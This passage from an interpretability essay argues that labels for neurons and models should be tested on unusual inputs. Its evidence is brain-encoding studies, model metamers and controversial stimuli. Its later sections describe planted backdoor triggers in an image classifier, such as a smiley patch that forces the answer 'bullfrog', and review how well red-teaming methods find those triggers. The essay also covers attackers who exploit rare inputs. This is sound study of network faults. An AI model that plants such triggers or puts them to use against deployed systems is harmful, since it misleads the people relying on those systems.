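4. Test the predictions on new photographs from the deployment distribution, on photographs from another collection, and on edited photographs that nobody used for matching or labelling.

Two reference scores would make the results easier to interpret. The score of a label from a random unit in the same layer gives the chance level, and the score of a label written directly for the partner gives the upper reference point. If these are 0.50 and 0.80 and the carried label scores 0.74, the carried label recovers 80% of the possible gain, using Armstrong and colleagues' calculation.

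The label should also be scored on the original unit, to distinguish labels that fit the original but fail to transfer to its partner from labels that fit neither.

The experiment could be fairly small, because researchers can compare the two labels on each unit. If the difference in score has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across units, 400 independent units would give the average difference to within about two points. Sampling networks would be harder than sampling units. Two networks could share an unusual quirk, so the researchers should repeat the test on several pairs of networks. They could run a similar test on language models, using passages written to activate a neuron instead of optimised images.

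## What ordinary inputs fail to reveal

Two units can respond almost identically to natural inputs and still detect different things, as the snow and husky units did. Rival models of a whole system can likewise agree on ordinary inputs. The strongest evidence against using only natural inputs comes from experiments that distinguished such models with inputs the systems rarely or never receive.

### Brain models on photographs and artificial images

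The Natural Scenes Dataset contains brain scans of eight people who together viewed more than 70,000 photographs. Researchers have used it in hundreds of projects, often to build encoding models, which predict the activity at each point of the visual cortex from an image. Like a filter, an encoding model is a numerical label, because researchers can test its predictions about what activates each point.

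In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the same eight people again with 284 mostly artificial images, called NSD-synthetic. These include 112 spiral gratings, 64 patches of coloured noise, 40 images of single words, and altered scenes such as line drawings. To build an encoding model, they ran the original photographs through an image network, reduced its activations to 250 numbers per image, and fitted a weighted sum of these to the scans. They then tested the model on new photographs and on the artificial images. They scored it by the share of explainable variance it predicted, which leaves out random variation that no model could predict.

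The study compared two pairs of networks. The first pair was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and a vision transformer, a more modern design. The second was two ResNet-50 networks trained differently. One learned to name the object in each photograph. The other, MoCo, was self-supervised, meaning that it learned without category names, by giving similar activations to altered copies of the same picture.

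| Networks | Better on photographs | Largest gap | Better on artificial images | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet in early visual areas, the transformer in later ones | 10 points | The transformer in both | 25 points |
| ResNet-50 and MoCo | MoCo in early areas, ResNet-50 in later ones | 5 points | MoCo in both | 10 points |

These gaps are the largest found anywhere in the visual cortex, so the average differences were smaller. The photographs did distinguish the models, but the artificial images separated them more clearly and sometimes reversed their ranking. Someone with only the photographs would have preferred AlexNet as a model of the early areas. Differences between scanning sessions don't explain this, because the artificial images still revealed more when the researchers trained and tested the models on photographs from separate sessions.

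It is less clear why MoCo did better. In an earlier version of their article, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) concluded that self-supervised networks are more robust models of the visual cortex, but the published version is more cautious. MoCo's training included grey and blurred copies of photographs, which resemble the artificial images more than ordinary colour photographs do, and 220 of the 284 artificial images had no colour. Comparing one pair of networks can't separate the effect of self-supervision from that of the training images. A ResNet-50 trained to name categories using the same altered copies would be a better comparison.

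The fitting step may also make different networks look alike on photographs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes this step as a major source of ambiguity when several networks predict the brain equally well. It tested such models with small, targeted changes to images and found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples matched the brain better than standard ones. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a useful control for such comparisons, which replaces people's judgements with simulated ones from one of 20 networks and checks whether the analysis identifies that network.

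Comparisons between networks and the brain can also depend on whether the images are natural or synthetic. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 image networks with human brain scans and measured whether each network handled unusual images better than its accuracy on ordinary ones would suggest. In later visual areas, networks that did so were more similar to the brain when the people scanned were looking at synthetic images, but not when they were looking at natural ones.

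### Different images with the same activations

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for artificial networks to find out which differences between inputs don't change a network's response.

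They ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activations, a, at one stage. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a′ holds the activations for the new image. They kept the result only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random images would, and if the network put both in the same category. In these networks each stage depends only on the ones before it, so all later stages match too.

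People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They usually recognised metamers made from the early stages of ten standard networks, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance for metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The results were similar for self-supervised networks and for two networks that recognise spoken words.

Suppose a unit's response is a + b, where a is the amount of snow in the picture and b is the strength of a faint pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs. In every photograph b is zero, so the label "snow" predicts the response perfectly. But a photograph with a = 3 has a metamer with a = 0 and b = 3, which contains no snow.

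Metamers don't push a unit beyond its natural range, as feature visualisations can, because they copy only activations that a real photograph produced. But a metamer's activations at earlier stages can be very different from the photograph's, so it may still produce the response through unusual processing, as Geirhos and colleagues found with feature visualisations.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across networks and stages, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect other networks and people. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though people still found the late-stage ones harder to recognise than natural images. Recognising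 objects therefore does not require these peculiarities.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested the same idea by matching several networks at once. The late-stage metamers became recognisable with four convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over an image, but not with four vision transformers. The convolutional result would be expected if each network had different peculiarities, since a change that didn't affect one network's activations would alter another's. However, the study measured recognisability with other networks, not with people.

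How well a network predicts responses to natural stimuli may be a poor guide to these peculiarities. For 17 speech networks, Feather and colleagues compared how recognisable a stage's metamers were with how well that stage predicted the auditory cortex's responses to natural sounds. The correlation was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 in a region that responds to speech, but the latter was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

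A model that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because its metamers would be identical to the originals, yet it would explain nothing about perception. Failing the test shows that a stage of the network can't account for what people recognise, but the brain may still have something like that stage. Single neurons, such as face cells, can also respond strongly to images that people don't recognise.

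Feather and colleagues also tried a constraint that favours smooth images, which made the metamers of a standard network somewhat easier to recognise. They left it out of the main experiments because it would hide the differences they wanted to find. MACO's constraint on feature visualisations has the same drawback.

### Images on which two models disagree

Metamers can reveal a property that nobody suspected. When researchers already have two rival models, they can search for an input on which the models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with image-classifying networks to find out which best predicts human judgements.

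To make an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they started from noise and raised the score

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives for a 7 being in the image. If A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7, the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. If both models are confident that they see a 7, the last term is close to zero and so is the score. The researchers used images with a score of at least 0.75. A person's answer to such an image must count against at least one of the models, and it may count against both.

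The first experiment tested nine models that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. The second experiment tested seven models that classify small photographs, with 60 people judging the images.

In both experiments, the model that best predicted people's judgements overall had learned something about what images of each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. But on ordinary digits, models trained only to tell digits apart predicted people's judgements better than the best overall model did, and on ordinary photographs, a standard classifier did best. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

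The overall result depends heavily on the choice of images, because about 88% of them were controversial. The result is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show which one would make fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

Golan and colleagues illustrate how a model can be right for the wrong reason. Owners usually photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by the traces the camera leaves in the image, and still agree with people on most photographs. It might be more accurate than a network that uses the animals' appearance.

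The same approach works for two rival labels. To decide between "wild animal" and "professional camera", a researcher needs a phone picture of a wolf or a studio portrait of a poodle. Such pictures exist, so the researcher can look for them before making synthetic ones. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) searched ordinary text and also altered natural sentences to find sentence pairs that two language models ranked differently. These pairs separated models that otherwise seemed equally good.

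This method requires someone to have thought of both labels. If every candidate label is wrong in the same way, the chosen pictures may not reveal the mistake.

### Faults planted in a network

For most networks, nobody knows which unusual inputs cause errors, so it is hard to tell whether a method for finding them works. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by retraining an image classifier to have 12 known faults. Each fault made the classifier give a wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain trigger. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

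| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that is already there | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The retraining planted a fault in the output unit for "bullfrog", which now also responds to smiley faces. The obvious label, "bullfrog", is therefore incomplete, but someone who tests it on ordinary photographs is unlikely to notice, because those photographs hardly ever contain smiley faces.

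Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble images to reveal what triggers a network's wrong answers. For each method, 100 people saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none generally worked when the trigger was a style. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods and had the highest average success rate, but the difference was not significant.

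Feature visualisations of the ten inner neurons that most increased the output for the wrong answer were less helpful than those of the output unit itself. The researchers suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons often show features that have little to do with the trigger. If so, even accurate labels for individual units might not reveal a fault.

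Casper and colleagues argue correctly that a method which depends on a dataset can't find a trigger that is missing from it, but this applies better to the patch and style triggers than to the object triggers. To plant each object trigger, they changed the category of about one in 1,500 training photographs, choosing ones that already contained the object. Trigger objects such as forks therefore did appear in ordinary photographs, and a researcher who looked at the photographs that most activated the "cicada" unit might have noticed the forks. Nobody in the study saw those photographs, so the study doesn't measure how well they compare with synthetic images.

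The study tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a network. Even when the pictures contained the trigger patch, most of these methods barely outperformed a simple program that marks edges, so having the right input is not always enough to find the cause.

One of the better methods combined natural and synthetic images. It synthesised a patch that made the network give the wrong answer, searched a collection of natural pictures for ones that produced similar activations, and pasted those into other photographs. People can usually describe a natural object more easily than a synthetic pattern, and the unusual combination can expose a fault that ordinary photographs don't.

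*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports newer results on the same benchmark. One team used an improved image generator to beat the earlier record of 49%. Teams also had to find four secret object triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries found all four. One used the improved generator, and the other made no images but tested how sensitive the network was to a long list of concepts, each represented by its name. Style triggers remained hard to find.

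According to the teams, both successful methods can compare the faulty network with an unaltered one. This makes the search easier, but a developer whose network picked up a fault during its original training may have no fault-free copy for comparison. The 2023 study acknowledges that planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural faults because the network learns them strongly.

### When a difference never arises in use

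A defender of natural inputs can accept all these results and deny that they matter for a label meant for ordinary use. No camera will produce a noise-like metamer by accident, so the label "snow" for the unit that computes a + b will not mislead a user who cares only about photographs. If we rejected every label that fails on some arrangement of pixels, we might have very few left.

This reply is sound if the excluded inputs never occur. For NSD-synthetic, that is only partly true. Its words and line drawings are unusual for the photograph collection, but people see such things every day. Gifford and colleagues cite work by Shirakawa and colleagues, who found that the Natural Scenes Dataset has limited variety. Some of the models' failures may therefore involve natural inputs that the collection left out. The spiral gratings are a better example of something people seldom see. The transformer-based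 models explained only 13% of the explainable variance for them, compared with 40% for altered scenes.

Inputs that are too rare to appear in a test sample can still occur in deployment. Suppose a label is wrong on one input in a million. A random sample of 10,000 inputs will probably miss the error, but a system that processes ten million inputs a day will receive about ten such inputs daily. Whether that matters depends on how harmful the errors are. A synthetic input can show what such a case might look like but not how common it is, which the researcher can then estimate by counting similar inputs in the system's records.

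The inputs a model receives in deployment can also change. Gifford and colleagues divided the brain responses to natural scenes into 15 groups, held back the group furthest from the others and trained encoding models on the rest. The models predicted responses to the held-back scenes less accurately than responses to other new photographs, but more accurately than responses to the artificial images. Researchers can therefore use natural images to test how a model handles changed inputs, as long as they hold back a distinct group of images.

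Artificial images are most useful when the developer doesn't know what will change and so can't sample the new setting in advance. But they may exaggerate the problem. Across the types of image in NSD-synthetic, accuracy tended to fall as the brain responses moved further from those used in training. The correlation was only −0.36, however, so distance alone would be a poor guide to where a particular label will fail.

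The reply is weakest when users are hostile. Let p(x) be how often an input x occurs in ordinary use, and let e(x) be 1 if the label is wrong on x and 0 otherwise. In ordinary use, the error rate is

Σ p(x)e(x).

An input that never occurs adds nothing to this sum. But an attacker who can supply an input for which e(x) = 1 can use it every time. The smiley-face patch may appear in no ordinary photographs today and in 5% of uploads after someone publishes the trick. Casper and colleagues point out in the 2023 study that many failures in deployment come from new features or deliberate attacks, which a test set may not contain.

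Which unusual inputs matter then depends on what an attacker can control. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, so even a noise-like metamer is a possible input. Someone standing in front of a security camera can hold up a printed patch or a fork, but has much less control over the pixels. A developer could test whether labels hold under the changes each kind of attacker could make, rather than for every image.

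Software can also produce unusual inputs without anyone intending an attack. Feather and colleagues expect that peculiarities like those they found will cause problems for programs that use a network to improve recordings. Such a program might adjust a noisy recording until the network's activations match those for clear speech. The result could be a metamer that the network classifies correctly but people hear as noise. Tests on ordinary recordings would not reveal this problem, because the program creates the unusual sound itself.
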